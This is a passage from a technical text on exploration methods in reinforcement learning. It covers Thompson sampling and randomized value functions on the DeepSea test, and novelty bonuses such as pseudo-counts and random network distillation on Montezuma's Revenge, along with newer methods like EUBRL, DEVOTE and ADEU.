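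Researchers are still working on this problem. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) tests a variant of Thompson sampling that favours hypotheses with high rewards, including when the posteriors are inaccurate. Favouring these hypotheses improves the theoretical regret in linear problems. *PFN-TS* (2026) applies Thompson sampling with prior-data fitted networks, which are pretrained on many synthetic datasets so they can make Bayesian predictions from new data without retraining.

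Exact calculation does not help if the model is wrong, as with the worn coin. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls the behaviour of Thompson sampling in that case "poorly understood". As news goes out of date, its click rate drifts in the same way. Suppose an article gets 80 clicks in its first 1,000 showings, after which its click rate drops to 2%, while a rival has a well-measured rate of 3%. A model that assumes constant click rates gives old and new showings equal weight, so the article's average takes another 5,000 showings to fall to 3%.

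## Finding a reward many steps away: the DeepSea test

On the Yahoo! front page, the choice of article had no effect on which visitor came next. In most reinforcement learning problems, an action also changes what the agent can do and learn afterwards, so the agent may have to take many unrewarding steps before it finds out anything useful. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) tests whether an agent can do this on a small problem that researchers now call DeepSea.

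DeepSea is a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. A boat starts each *episode* (one run of the task) in the top left cell. At every step it moves down one row and either left or right, so an episode lasts $N$ steps. The boat can reach the chest in the bottom right cell only by going right every time. Each move right along this diagonal gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, while moves left give 0. In the original version, the chest is equally likely to contain treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$, and its contents stay the same across episodes.

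The agent has two buttons. The button that moves it right varies at random from cell to cell, so it can't succeed by pressing the same button everywhere. If the chest contains treasure, moving right at every step earns 0.99.

### Why random moves fail

An agent that presses buttons at random reaches the chest with probability $2^{-N}$. For $N=10$ this is 1 in 1,024, so it needs 1,024 episodes on average. For $N=50$ it needs about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take 36 years at a million episodes per second. (Osband and colleagues write "over a quintillion", which is about a thousand times too many.)

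The ε-greedy rule does even worse because going right carries a small penalty. With ε at 10%, the agent goes right on only 5% of steps in cells where it already knows what the buttons do. If it knows this for every cell and $N=10$, the chance of going right ten times in a row is about one in 10 trillion.

An agent that never explores on purpose may never open the chest. It values the unopened chest at 0, the average of treasure and bomb, so even a tiny penalty keeps it away. Applying a bandit method separately to each step has the same problem. The agent then tries an action only if it expects a reward or immediate information, and pressing the button for "right" in the first cell offers neither once the agent knows what that button does.

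Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for exploration that also considers what an action will let the agent learn later. In DeepSea, this means going right wherever the agent knows which button does so, and pressing either button where it doesn't. The agent then learns the buttons in at least one more diagonal cell each episode, so about 50 episodes are enough for $N=50$. An optimistic agent, which assumes the chest contains treasure until it has opened it, behaves this way.

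### Carrying uncertainty back from the chest

Suppose $N=50$ and the agent has learned what the buttons do in the first cell. It knows what reward going right gives ($-0.0002$) and where the boat will end up, so it is certain of the next reward and the next state. But the best total reward available from the first cell is still equally likely to be 0.99 or 0. That uncertainty comes from a chest 49 rows further down.

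The Bellman equation carries this uncertainty back from each state to the one before it. If the delivery robot's estimate for the hall at the end of the right corridor has a standard deviation of 4, the value of turning right has a standard deviation of $0.9\times4=3.6$, even if the robot knows everything about the corridor itself.

This is epistemic uncertainty about the expected total reward. *Distributional* reinforcement learning also replaces a single value with a distribution, but that distribution describes how much the total reward varies by chance. Osband and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because only the epistemic distribution narrows around the true value as data accumulate.

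### Drawing a whole environment

*Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, or PSRL, is Thompson sampling applied to entire environments. Before each episode, the agent draws one complete set of transition probabilities and rewards from its posterior. It calculates the best policy for that sampled environment by working backwards from the last step, and follows the policy until the episode ends. Then it updates the posterior with what it has observed.

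Until the agent opens the chest in DeepSea, half of the environments it draws contain treasure. It heads for the chest in episodes where it draws one of these environments, so it learns the best policy in about $2N$ episodes on average.

The agent must keep the same draw for the whole episode. If it drew again at every step, it would go right on only half the steps, and its chance of reaching the chest would fall back to $2^{-N}$. Osband and colleagues criticize a 1998 method by Dearden and colleagues for drawing a new value function at every step.

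PSRL needs a model of every state and must solve the model again for each new draw. This is feasible for the 2,500 cells of a 50 by 50 grid, but not for a robot with camera input.

### Randomized value functions

A cheaper approach is to draw a value function directly, without drawing an environment first. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) proposed a method for this called randomized least-squares value iteration, or RLSVI, for values that are weighted sums of features. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

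1. It copies its stored transitions and adds a random number with variance $v$ to each reward.
2. It draws a random set of weights from the prior.
3. It fits the value function by regression, which pulls the fitted weights towards the random ones. It first fits the rewards alone, then each reward plus the fitted value of the next state, and repeats this until it has covered all the steps of an episode.
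4. It takes the action with the highest fitted value in every state until the episode ends.

The added noise works because of a fact about linear regression. Given inputs $x_n$ and targets $y_n$, the weights

$$\tilde\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1v\sum_n\left(y_n+z_n-x_n\theta\right)^2+\frac1\lambda\left\|\hat\theta-\theta\right\|^2$$

are an exact draw from the posterior if each $z_n$ is fresh noise with the same variance $v$ as the noise in the data, and $\hat\theta$ is a draw from the prior, whose variance is $\lambda$. A single fit to a noisy copy of the data therefore does the work of sampling from the posterior. For value functions this is only an approximation, since the targets themselves contain estimates.

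With a separate value for each state and action and a very weak prior, the noise added to a value is the average of $n$ random numbers, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{v/n}$, so an action tried once gets ten times as much noise as one tried 100 times. The regression carries this noise back to earlier states. In some episodes a rarely tried action will look better than it is, and the agent will head for it from many steps away.

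The agent must also use the same noise each time it repeats the regression in step 3. With fresh noise each time, high and low draws for the same action would partly cancel out over a long horizon, and the agent would be less likely to try to reach distant states it hasn't explored.

### Bootstrapped DQN and random priors

Refitting a neural network from scratch before each episode would take too long. Osband and colleagues therefore describe a version that trains several value functions in parallel, each on its own altered copy of the data, and follows one chosen at random in each episode. *Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) applies this idea to the deep Q-network, a neural network that had learned to play Atari games. Each value function learns from a different resampling of the data. A simple way to resample is to add each new transition to each value function's memory with probability one half.

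But if no episode has reached the chest, no resampled dataset contains the treasure, and all the value functions may predict that going right only lowers the total reward. *Randomized prior functions* (2018) addresses this with fixed random prior networks, which make the members' value estimates differ for cells the agent hasn't visited. Some members will happen to assign the chest a high value, and the agent heads for it in episodes when it follows one of them.

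Osband and colleagues warn that training can still become unstable, and that the estimates may even diverge, because each value function learns largely from episodes in which the agent was following a different one.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

It is also possible to calculate how uncertainty spreads, without drawing samples. O'Donoghue and colleagues derived an equation for this in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017). In a version with a discount factor, it is

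$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[u(s',a')\right]$$

Here $u$ is the variance of the value estimate and $\nu$ is the local uncertainty about what action $a$ does in state $s$. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. For the robot at the junction, $\nu$ is 0 and the hall has a variance of 16, so $u=0.81\times16=12.96$. Its square root is 3.6, as before.

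*Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) restates that the equation has exactly one solution for any policy. In a small environment, the agent can estimate $\nu$ from how often it has tried each action. In a large one, it can use *pseudo-counts*, which estimate how often it has been in similar situations.

The equation adds variances, while many exploration methods add a bonus to the reward at each step, which amounts to adding standard deviations. Suppose a path has 50 steps, and the agent's estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Bonuses of one standard deviation per step add up to 5, but the standard deviation of the total is only 0.71. A simple bonus can therefore greatly exaggerate the uncertainty of long paths. Osband and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that give each state its own bonus and ignore how the errors combine.

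### Guarantees, and how learning time grows with N

For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $L$ episodes of $H$ steps, Osband and colleagues prove that the expected regret of RLSVI is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{SAHL}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than order $H\sqrt{SAL}$ in every environment. The two formulas differ by a factor of $\sqrt H$, but they aren't fully comparable. The limit applies to the worst environment, while the RLSVI bound is an average over environments drawn from a particular prior. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) later proved a polynomial bound for the worst case too, although tighter ones exist for other methods.

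DeepSea has $H=N$ and $S=N^2$, so the average bound suggests that RLSVI's learning time grows as $N^5$. The predicted growth for UCRL2, an optimistic method that plans for the best environment consistent with its data, is $N^7$. Osband and colleagues measured learning time as the first episode at which average regret per episode fell to 0.5 or less, and its growth largely matched these predictions. PSRL appeared to do better than its bound of $N^5$.

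Going from $N=10$ to $N=50$ multiplies $N^5$ by about 3,000 and $N^7$ by about 78,000. With random moves, the expected number of episodes grows about a trillionfold. Even $N^5$ episodes is far more than the $2N$ above, but the $2N$ figure is for an agent that is given everything except what the buttons do and what the chest contains. RLSVI starts without this information. In particular, it isn't given the fact that a button always has the same effect, so it has to keep testing them.

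In a comparison at $N=10$, PSRL had the lowest regret, followed by RLSVI and then UCRL2. These results average only ten runs, half with treasure and half with a bomb. Osband and colleagues also sped up all three methods by giving RLSVI 1/75 of the noise variance their proof requires and making PSRL and UCRL2 treat each observed transition as if it had occurred ten times. They report that these changes don't alter how learning time scales with $N$.

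### EUBRL: less weight on estimates that are still guesses

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, start from a weakness of exploration bonuses. A bonus leaves the estimated reward at full weight even when that estimate is little more than a guess. Their method replaces the usual sum with a weighted average:

$$r_{\text{guided}}=(1-P_U)\,\hat r+P_U\,\mathcal{E},\qquad P_U=\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}}$$

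Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $\mathcal{E}$ is the epistemic uncertainty about the reward and the next state, and $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. Suppose $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ is 1, $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.9, and an early estimate of the reward could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Adding $\mathcal{E}$ as a simple bonus would give a reward between 1.1 and 1.7, while the guided reward would be between 0.83 and 0.89. As $\mathcal{E}$ shrinks, the guided reward approaches $\hat r$. The agent plans with the guided reward in its average model of the environment, which carries the uncertainty back to earlier states.

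For an agent that acts for $T$ steps without resets, Ma and Lee prove a regret bound of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}}+\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches the best possible rate once $T$ reaches $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$. They also bound the number of steps on which the agent's policy falls short of the best one by more than a given amount. As far as they know, EUBRL is the first method of its kind to come close to the theoretical limit on this number without a simulator that can be queried at will. These guarantees are for very long runs. With 2,500 states, two actions and $\gamma=0.99$, $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$ is about 3 trillion steps.

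Ma and Lee also show how EUBRL can fail. In a problem with two actions, a prior that is confidently wrong can make the agent choose the worse one indefinitely, with high probability. The Normal-Gamma, a common prior for rewards, bases uncertainty on how much the observed rewards vary, so the uncertainty can disappear too soon in an environment without randomness. Ma and Lee still used this prior in their experiments because it adapted more smoothly across their varied environments.

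On Chain, a standard test with five states, EUBRL earned an average of 3,473 over 500 runs, compared with 3,158 for PSRL. An older variance-based method earned 3,465, too close to EUBRL's score to tell which method is better. On Loop, EUBRL earned 395 and PSRL earned 377. An agent that planned with the same kind of average model but had no exploration bonus earned 233.

Most methods solved the ordinary version of DeepSea, but PSRL scaled poorly as the grid grew. Ma and Lee suspect that it drew new environments too often. Osband and colleagues, by contrast, found that PSRL scaled well, possibly because their version counted every transition ten times, which would have narrowed its posterior much faster. Ma and Lee also built a harder DeepSea with random rewards, random transitions and a distracting reward in another corner. A version of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved it in all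 20 runs at every size tested.

LazyChain is another test, designed to penalise short-sighted agents. The agent starts in the middle of a row of $2N+1$ states, and each move gives a reward of −1 until it reaches an end. With $N=10$, the reward is 9 at the left end and 19 at the right, so going straight to them gives totals of 0 and 10. Doing nothing also gives 0, so an agent that has found only the left end has no reason to move. EUBRL again did better than the other methods, even with very noisy transitions.

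### Optimism with a learned model

EUBRL keeps a separate record for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. Such a robot can train a neural network to predict what its actions will do. If the network can also estimate its own epistemic uncertainty, the robot can explore where the predictions are least reliable. SOMBRL, a 2025 method by Sukhija and colleagues, uses this uncertainty to explore optimistically, and their related method MaxInfoRL explores by seeking information gain.

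### DEVOTE: three failures of neural value functions

Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead estimated uncertainty directly in a neural value function, without a model of the environment. They built on epistemic neural networks and found three reasons why earlier versions were unreliable. Their method, DEVOTE, addresses each one.

Ordinary random priors lost their uncertainty between data points partly because they were almost straight lines over the range tested, so cancelling them at the data points also cancelled them in between. DEVOTE's prior imitates a Gaussian process using a random sum of cosine waves, with a *length scale* that sets how quickly the waves vary.

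Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this on eight standard regression datasets, holding out the middle third of the data along one input. They measured how often a held-out point with a large error got a higher uncertainty than a familiar point. The cosine prior scored 0.844, the ordinary random prior 0.749 and a plain ensemble 0.734, where guessing would score 0.5. But the ensemble's uncertainty had the strongest correlation with the size of the errors, at 0.304 compared with 0.176 for the cosine prior. The cosine prior is therefore better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but not at predicting the size of the errors.

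**The random prior leaks into the reward.** With a trained network $f$ and a fixed prior $g$, ordinary value learning fits $f$ as if the reward were

$$\tilde r=r+\gamma g(s',a')-g(s,a)$$

Suppose the real reward is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the prior is 0.8 in the current state and −0.5 in the next, $f$ learns from an apparent reward of −1.25. DEVOTE avoids this by using three separate networks. One learns the task's value from real rewards only. Another, the corrector, learns to cancel the prior in states the agent has visited. The remainder is small in familiar states and usually large elsewhere, so DEVOTE uses it to measure novelty. The third network learns how much novelty the agent can expect to reach later.

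In a test with a fixed policy on a simulated cart and pole, this separation gave more accurate values and better distinguished familiar states from unfamiliar ones. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, it improved the uncertainty estimates only when the prior varied slowly enough. Value predictions were still poor in some rarely visited states.

DEVOTE also sums the absolute values of the remaining novelty, so positives and negatives can't cancel. This resembles the summing of bonuses that the uncertainty Bellman equation avoids, but it led to better exploration in the two continuous reward-free tests below.

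**The networks lose the ability to adapt.** As the agent explores, familiar places stop being novel, so its exploration target changes. Networks trained for a long time on a changing target can become unable to follow it. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, a growing share of the neurons became almost inactive, and the agent eventually stopped making progress.

DEVOTE's remedy is a *soft reset* every 250,000 steps, which replaces the weights of the novelty network and the exploration policy with an equal mix of their current values and new random ones. It leaves the task's value network unchanged. In the U-shaped maze, stronger resets led to better coverage. Inactive neurons can't be the whole explanation, though, because moderate resets nearly eliminated them and the agent still explored too little.

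### Five environments and four baselines

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four baselines, running each method five times per environment. All the methods were built on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). The first baseline was SAC alone, which explores only by adding randomness to its actions. The second was random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching states where a trained network can't yet predict the output of a fixed random one. The third was Thompson sampling with an ensemble and random priors. The fourth was a version of SOMBRL that trained its policy on real experience, rather than on experience generated by its model as the original does.

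Three tests had no task reward and measured how much of the environment each agent visited. They were a 50 by 50 DeepSea, a spiral maze, and Cheetah, where the measure was the range of speeds the agent reached. DeepSea ran for 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes, and the other two ran for 5 million.

The remaining two tasks ran for 40 million steps and had rewards that could trap an agent. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earned reward for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocked the direct route. In PickAndPlace, a robot arm earned reward for lifting a cube, but the reward didn't indicate where to put it.

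| Environment | DEVOTE | Random network distillation | Thompson sampling | SOMBRL (adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea | level with the best baseline | better than SAC | little gain over SAC | better than SAC |
| Spiral maze | best | failed | did well | better than SAC |
| Cheetah | best | better than SAC | little gain over SAC | better than SAC |
| AntMaze | best | solved the task | did not solve it | did not solve it |
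| PickAndPlace | best | covered less than SAC | lower return than DEVOTE | lower return than DEVOTE |

Random network distillation and Thompson sampling each did well in some environments and badly in others. Random network distillation was the only baseline to solve AntMaze, but it failed in the spiral maze, where Thompson sampling did well. Results in one of these mazes therefore did not predict results in the other.

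Thompson sampling's weak result on DeepSea is surprising, since randomized value functions do well there when the values are stored in a table. The test may not have suited Thompson sampling, because the method explores to find reward and this version of DeepSea had none. It may also have done poorly because its ensemble used ordinary random networks as priors.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed DEVOTE's components one at a time and found that learning reward and novelty separately helped in all three reward-free tests. Soft resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the frontier keeps moving. The cosine prior and the separate learning mattered most for Cheetah. On DeepSea, the choice of prior made little difference because each cell has its own input and almost any random function can distinguish the cells.

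DEVOTE's sensitivity to its length scale is a weakness. A poor choice reduced coverage considerably, and the best value was 1 in the spiral maze but 7.5 for Cheetah, the two ends of the range tested. Diaz-Bone and colleagues picked the value for each environment after preliminary runs, which may have given DEVOTE an advantage over baselines that shared one set of settings. On a new task, such runs would add to the experience the method needs.

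The paper offers no theoretical guarantee that DEVOTE's uncertainty is calibrated or that it explores efficiently. All five environments are simulations in which the agent receives exact measurements such as positions and speeds. The cosine prior assumes that similar measurements mean similar situations. This may not hold for camera images, because a small shift of the camera changes almost every pixel.

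## Rewarding novelty in a video game: Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari 2600 game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze, collects keys and jewels, and avoids skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges. The first level has 24 rooms. An agent sees only the screen, and its reward is the points it scores. As in DeepSea, the agent must take many steps before it earns any reward, but there are far too many possible screens to store a separate value for each.

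The first reward is a key in the starting room. To get it, the agent must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a platform, climb down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random moves earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. They explain that the probabilities of getting past each obstacle multiply. For example, five obstacles with a 1 in 14 chance each would give odds of about 1 in 540,000.

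### Why deep Q-learning scored zero

The deep Q-network (DQN), which uses ε-greedy exploration, scored 0 on this game after 200 million frames of training, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Until DQN finds a reward, the Bellman equation gives it only zeros to learn from, so it can't learn which actions are better.

Poor exploration only partly explains why Montezuma's Revenge is difficult. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that even a random agent finds the key every few hundred thousand steps, and that some later agents reach about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. The agent must also learn from its few successes and connect each reward with actions it took hundreds of steps earlier. A reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99,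 and for 74% with a factor of 0.999. Using the higher factor for the game's own rewards greatly improved the score of the paper's agent.

### Counting visits

An *exploration bonus* gives the agent something to learn from before it scores any points. The agent trains on

$$r=r_{\text{game}}+\beta\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. The simplest bonus is $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried this action in this state. The error of an average over $n$ observations also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so the bonus follows the width of the error bar. A bonus of $1/n$ shrinks too fast. After 100 visits it is 0.01, compared with 0.1, and Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus this small can guarantee near-optimal learning.

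Plain counts are useless in Montezuma's Revenge because the same screen rarely appears twice. The skull alone keeps changing the picture. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with *pseudo-counts*, which also treat similar screens as partly familiar. They use a density model, which assigns a probability to every screen based on the screens so far. At each step:

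1. The model gives the current screen a probability $\rho$.
2. The model trains on that screen once and gives it a new probability $\rho'$.
3. The agent calculates the pseudo-count

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

4. It receives a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N+0.01}$.

If the probability rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011, the pseudo-count is about 10 and the bonus is 0.016. If it rises to 0.0020 instead, the screen was much less familiar, so the pseudo-count is about 1 and the bonus is 0.050.

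Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for a completed crossing was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings. It was only a fraction of that number, so pseudo-counts are better for comparing how often screens have appeared than as literal counts.

Their agent consistently got through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) later replaced their simple density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images.

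### Rewarding surprise

An agent can also measure novelty by how badly it predicts what happens next. It trains a *dynamics model* $f$, which takes the current state and action and predicts the next state. The bonus is the squared error

$$r_{\text{bonus}}=\left\|f(s,a)-\phi(s')\right\|^2$$

where $\phi$ turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers, or features. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, a 2017 method by Pathak and colleagues, learns these features by training a second model to work out which action led from one screen to the next. This encourages the features to leave out anything the agent can't affect.

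In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, an overlapping team (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this bonus without any game score in 54 environments. Agents with learned features scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The team suggests that game designers tend to put rewards where a curious player would go. In some games, however, the curious agent did worse than random play.

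Another option is to train several dynamics models $f_1,\dots,f_K$ from different starting weights and reward their disagreement:

$$r_{\text{bonus}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|f_k(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\right\|^2$$

Here $\bar f$ is their average prediction. This bonus doesn't depend on what actually happens next, so the agent can calculate it before acting.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, computes a novelty bonus without predicting the future. It uses two networks that both take a screen as input. The *target* has random weights that never change, and the *predictor* learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. It is small for familiar screens and usually larger for new ones.

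In principle, the predictor could learn to match the target on every possible screen, and the bonus would disappear. Burda and colleagues checked for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a few examples of another digit, and its error on the other digit fell only as they added more examples of it. They also relate RND to the random priors of the previous section, since RND's prediction error resembles the variance of an ensemble that has learned to output zero.

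Their agent estimates the value of future points and future bonuses separately. A "game over" ends the episode only for points. The estimate of future bonuses continues into the next game because the agent can still discover new things there, and stopping it at "game over" would make the agent too cautious about dangerous jumps. If the estimate of future points also continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

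### Scores, frames and the human reference

Burda and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran most of their experiments for 1.97 billion frames. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021, first published in 2020), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested several bonuses with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN.

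| Agent | Score | Frames | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with pseudo-counts, best run | 6,600 | 100 million | Bellemare and colleagues |
| Rainbow with pseudo-counts or RND | about 5,000 | 200 million | Ali Taïga and colleagues |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 1.97 billion | Burda and colleagues |
| PPO with dynamics prediction error | 400 | 1.97 billion | Burda and colleagues |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | 1.97 billion | Burda and colleagues |
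| PPO with RND, 1,024 parallel games | 10,070 | 16 billion | Burda and colleagues |
| Average human | 4,753 | – | Burda and colleagues |

The human reference score is low compared with expert play. Salimans and Chen mention expert scores more than ten times their own 71,500, or over 700,000.

The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last room is behind two doors. The agent must therefore save two keys and give up the points for opening easier doors. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too small to make up for those points. They conclude that RND helps with short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not with plans that cover a whole level.

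### The noisy television

Suppose a television in the maze switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can never predict the next picture, so a bonus for prediction error keeps rewarding it for pressing the button. Even a perfect dynamics model would still make these errors, because they are aleatoric.

Burda and colleagues built this test for their curiosity study, using a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. The agent never found the reward without a bonus, but usually learned to reach it every time with a prediction-error bonus. Adding a television and a button to change the channel drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned the task after long training.

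The same problem explains the 400 points in the table. The Atari test setup repeats the agent's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent at the boundary between two rooms therefore can't predict whether its next step will take it across. The agent with the dynamics bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where its predictions kept failing.

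RND avoids this trap because the target's output depends only on the current screen and contains no randomness. Both rooms soon become familiar, even if the crossing between them is unpredictable. Visit counts also avoid the trap. If a television has 30 channels and the agent has pressed the button 3,000 times, it has seen each channel about 100 times, so a $1/\sqrt n$ bonus has fallen to a tenth of its original size.

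A television that shows static is harder to handle, because every picture is new. Exact counts never rise above 1, so the bonus never shrinks. Pseudo-counts and RND can still work, but only if their networks learn to treat all static alike.

### Remedies

If a fair coin toss counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. A prediction-error bonus therefore stays at 0.25 forever.

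A disagreement bonus eventually falls to 0 because all the models come to predict 0.5. But Young's experiments, described earlier, showed that an ensemble's members can agree while an important uncertainty remains, so the bonus may disappear too soon.

*Learning progress* rewards the fall in error after a new observation, $e_n-e_{n+1}$. For the coin this is $0.25-0.25=0$. Burda and colleagues note that such methods tend to need too much computation for large-scale training. Pseudo-counts are a substitute that needs less computation. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the density model, the information gain from a screen is at most $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. A bonus of that size therefore encourages at least as much exploration as rewarding the information gain itself.

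The agent can also estimate the aleatoric part and subtract it. If its model predicts a variance of 0.25 for the coin, the bonus is again $0.25-0.25=0$. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tests this approach in a grid of rooms where one action fills about half of the agent's view with random values. This noise made an ordinary prediction-error agent visit far fewer states but barely affected the agent that estimated the noise. Without the noise, both explored about equally well. However, the model may mistake an unfamiliar room for a noisy one and remove the bonus where the agent should explore.

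Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, go further and penalise randomness. Their agent learns a distribution over the total reward, accounting for its uncertainty about the distribution's parameters, and picks the action with the highest mean minus variance. It beat three other uncertainty-based methods on two Atari games with sparse rewards and on a driving simulator. But this rule has no term that draws the agent towards unfamiliar states, so it addresses the agent's attraction to noise more directly than the problem of finding a distant key.

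The two newer methods from the previous section are designed to keep noise out of the bonus from the start. EUBRL (2025) rewards only epistemic uncertainty, and DEVOTE (2026) measures novelty against a fixed random function, which gives it much the same protection as RND.

### Gains that did not carry over

Researchers often tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, and each group used its own learning algorithm and amount of training. Ali Taïga and colleagues put the bonuses into the same Rainbow agent and ran each version five times. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count all beat ε-greedy easily, but RND was no better than the older pseudo-counts. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module did only slightly better than the agents without a bonus.

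On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses did not perform visibly differently from ε-greedy, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly better. Across all 60 Atari games, the bonuses lowered scores about as often as they raised them. Neither retuning two of the bonuses on five easier games nor training for a billion frames on the hard games changed this overall result. Noisy Networks, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights, was the only method with fairly consistent gains across the full set, but it did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge.

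Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that better learning algorithms may explain more of the progress on this game than better bonuses do. Their results apply to bonuses added to one particular agent, without other parts of the original systems, such as RND's separate values for points and bonuses. A complete RND agent might therefore benefit more from extra training. Bellemare and colleagues had found a wider benefit with a different algorithm, A3C, which failed to learn 15 of 60 games without pseudo-counts and 10 with them.

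However, *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) supports the criticism. It finds that bonuses often help on hard games but significantly reduce scores on the rest. Its method, εz-greedy, repeats a random action for a random number of steps, which takes the agent further than a series of unrelated moves. This improved results on the hard games with little or no loss on the others.

### Returning first, then exploring

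The highest scores came from methods that made the game easier to explore. Salimans and Chen recorded one successful game and started their agent just before the end of the recording. Once the agent could match the recorded score from there often enough, they moved the starting point back a little and repeated this until it could play from the beginning. The agent scored 74,500 after about 50 billion frames, compared with 71,500 in the recording. Its average score fell to about 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of the agent's actions, so it had partly memorised the route.

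Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs no recording of human play. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it got there. It picks one of these places, restores the game to that point and explores from there with random moves. Afterwards it trains a policy on the best routes, so that it can play without restoring the game. Ali Taïga and colleagues cite a score of 400,000 for a version that used information people had chosen for this game, such as which room the agent was in.

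Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, still uses novelty bonuses. It learns many policies, each with a different weight on novelty and a different discount factor, and a bandit algorithm chooses which one to follow in each episode. It was the first agent to beat the standard human reference on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames. In 2022 DeepMind described a successor that needed about 200 times fewer frames.

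Beating the average human score on this game is therefore no longer an open problem, but researchers still use the game to compare bonuses. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), for example, tests a variant of RND in which the target network also learns. A high score is hard to interpret without knowing how much training the agent had, whether it could restore earlier positions, and how well the method does on other games.

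### When to explore

Go-Explore returns to the edge of the area it has already explored before it tries anything new. An ε-greedy agent makes random moves at the same rate throughout, even on a path it has already learned. If that path is 60 steps long and ε is 10%, the agent reaches the end without a random move only about once in 560 attempts. A novelty bonus can also lead an agent away from a path before it reaches the end.

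Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, let uncertainty decide when the agent explores. Their framework, ADEU, draws each action from a distribution

$$a\sim D\big(\pi(s),\,g(f(s))\big)$$

The distribution is centred on $\pi(s)$, the action the agent currently estimates to be best. The spread increases with $f(s)$, the agent's uncertainty in that state, so the agent varies its actions more where it is more uncertain. The function $g$ keeps the spread within limits. Any of the novelty measures above can serve as $f$. Go-Explore is a special case in which $f$ has only two values, one for returning and one for exploring.

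ADEU's first test was on a 1,500 by 1,500 grid with holes and only one safe path, where steps closer to the goal gave larger rewards. ADEU averaged a reward of 88,854, compared with 36,070 for an optimistic ensemble, 393 for an agent that used the same visit counts as a bonus, and 334 for ε-greedy. ADEU learned the path in 4,515 episodes and the ensemble in 16,800, while the other two never learned it.

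On six simulated robot tasks, some version of ADEU always came first or close to it, but the best measure of uncertainty varied by task. On the two-legged Walker2d, ADEU with RND averaged 745, compared with 564 for constant random noise and 1 for RND used as a bonus. ADEU with ensemble disagreement averaged only 413 there, although it was the best method on the harder Ant and Humanoid tasks.

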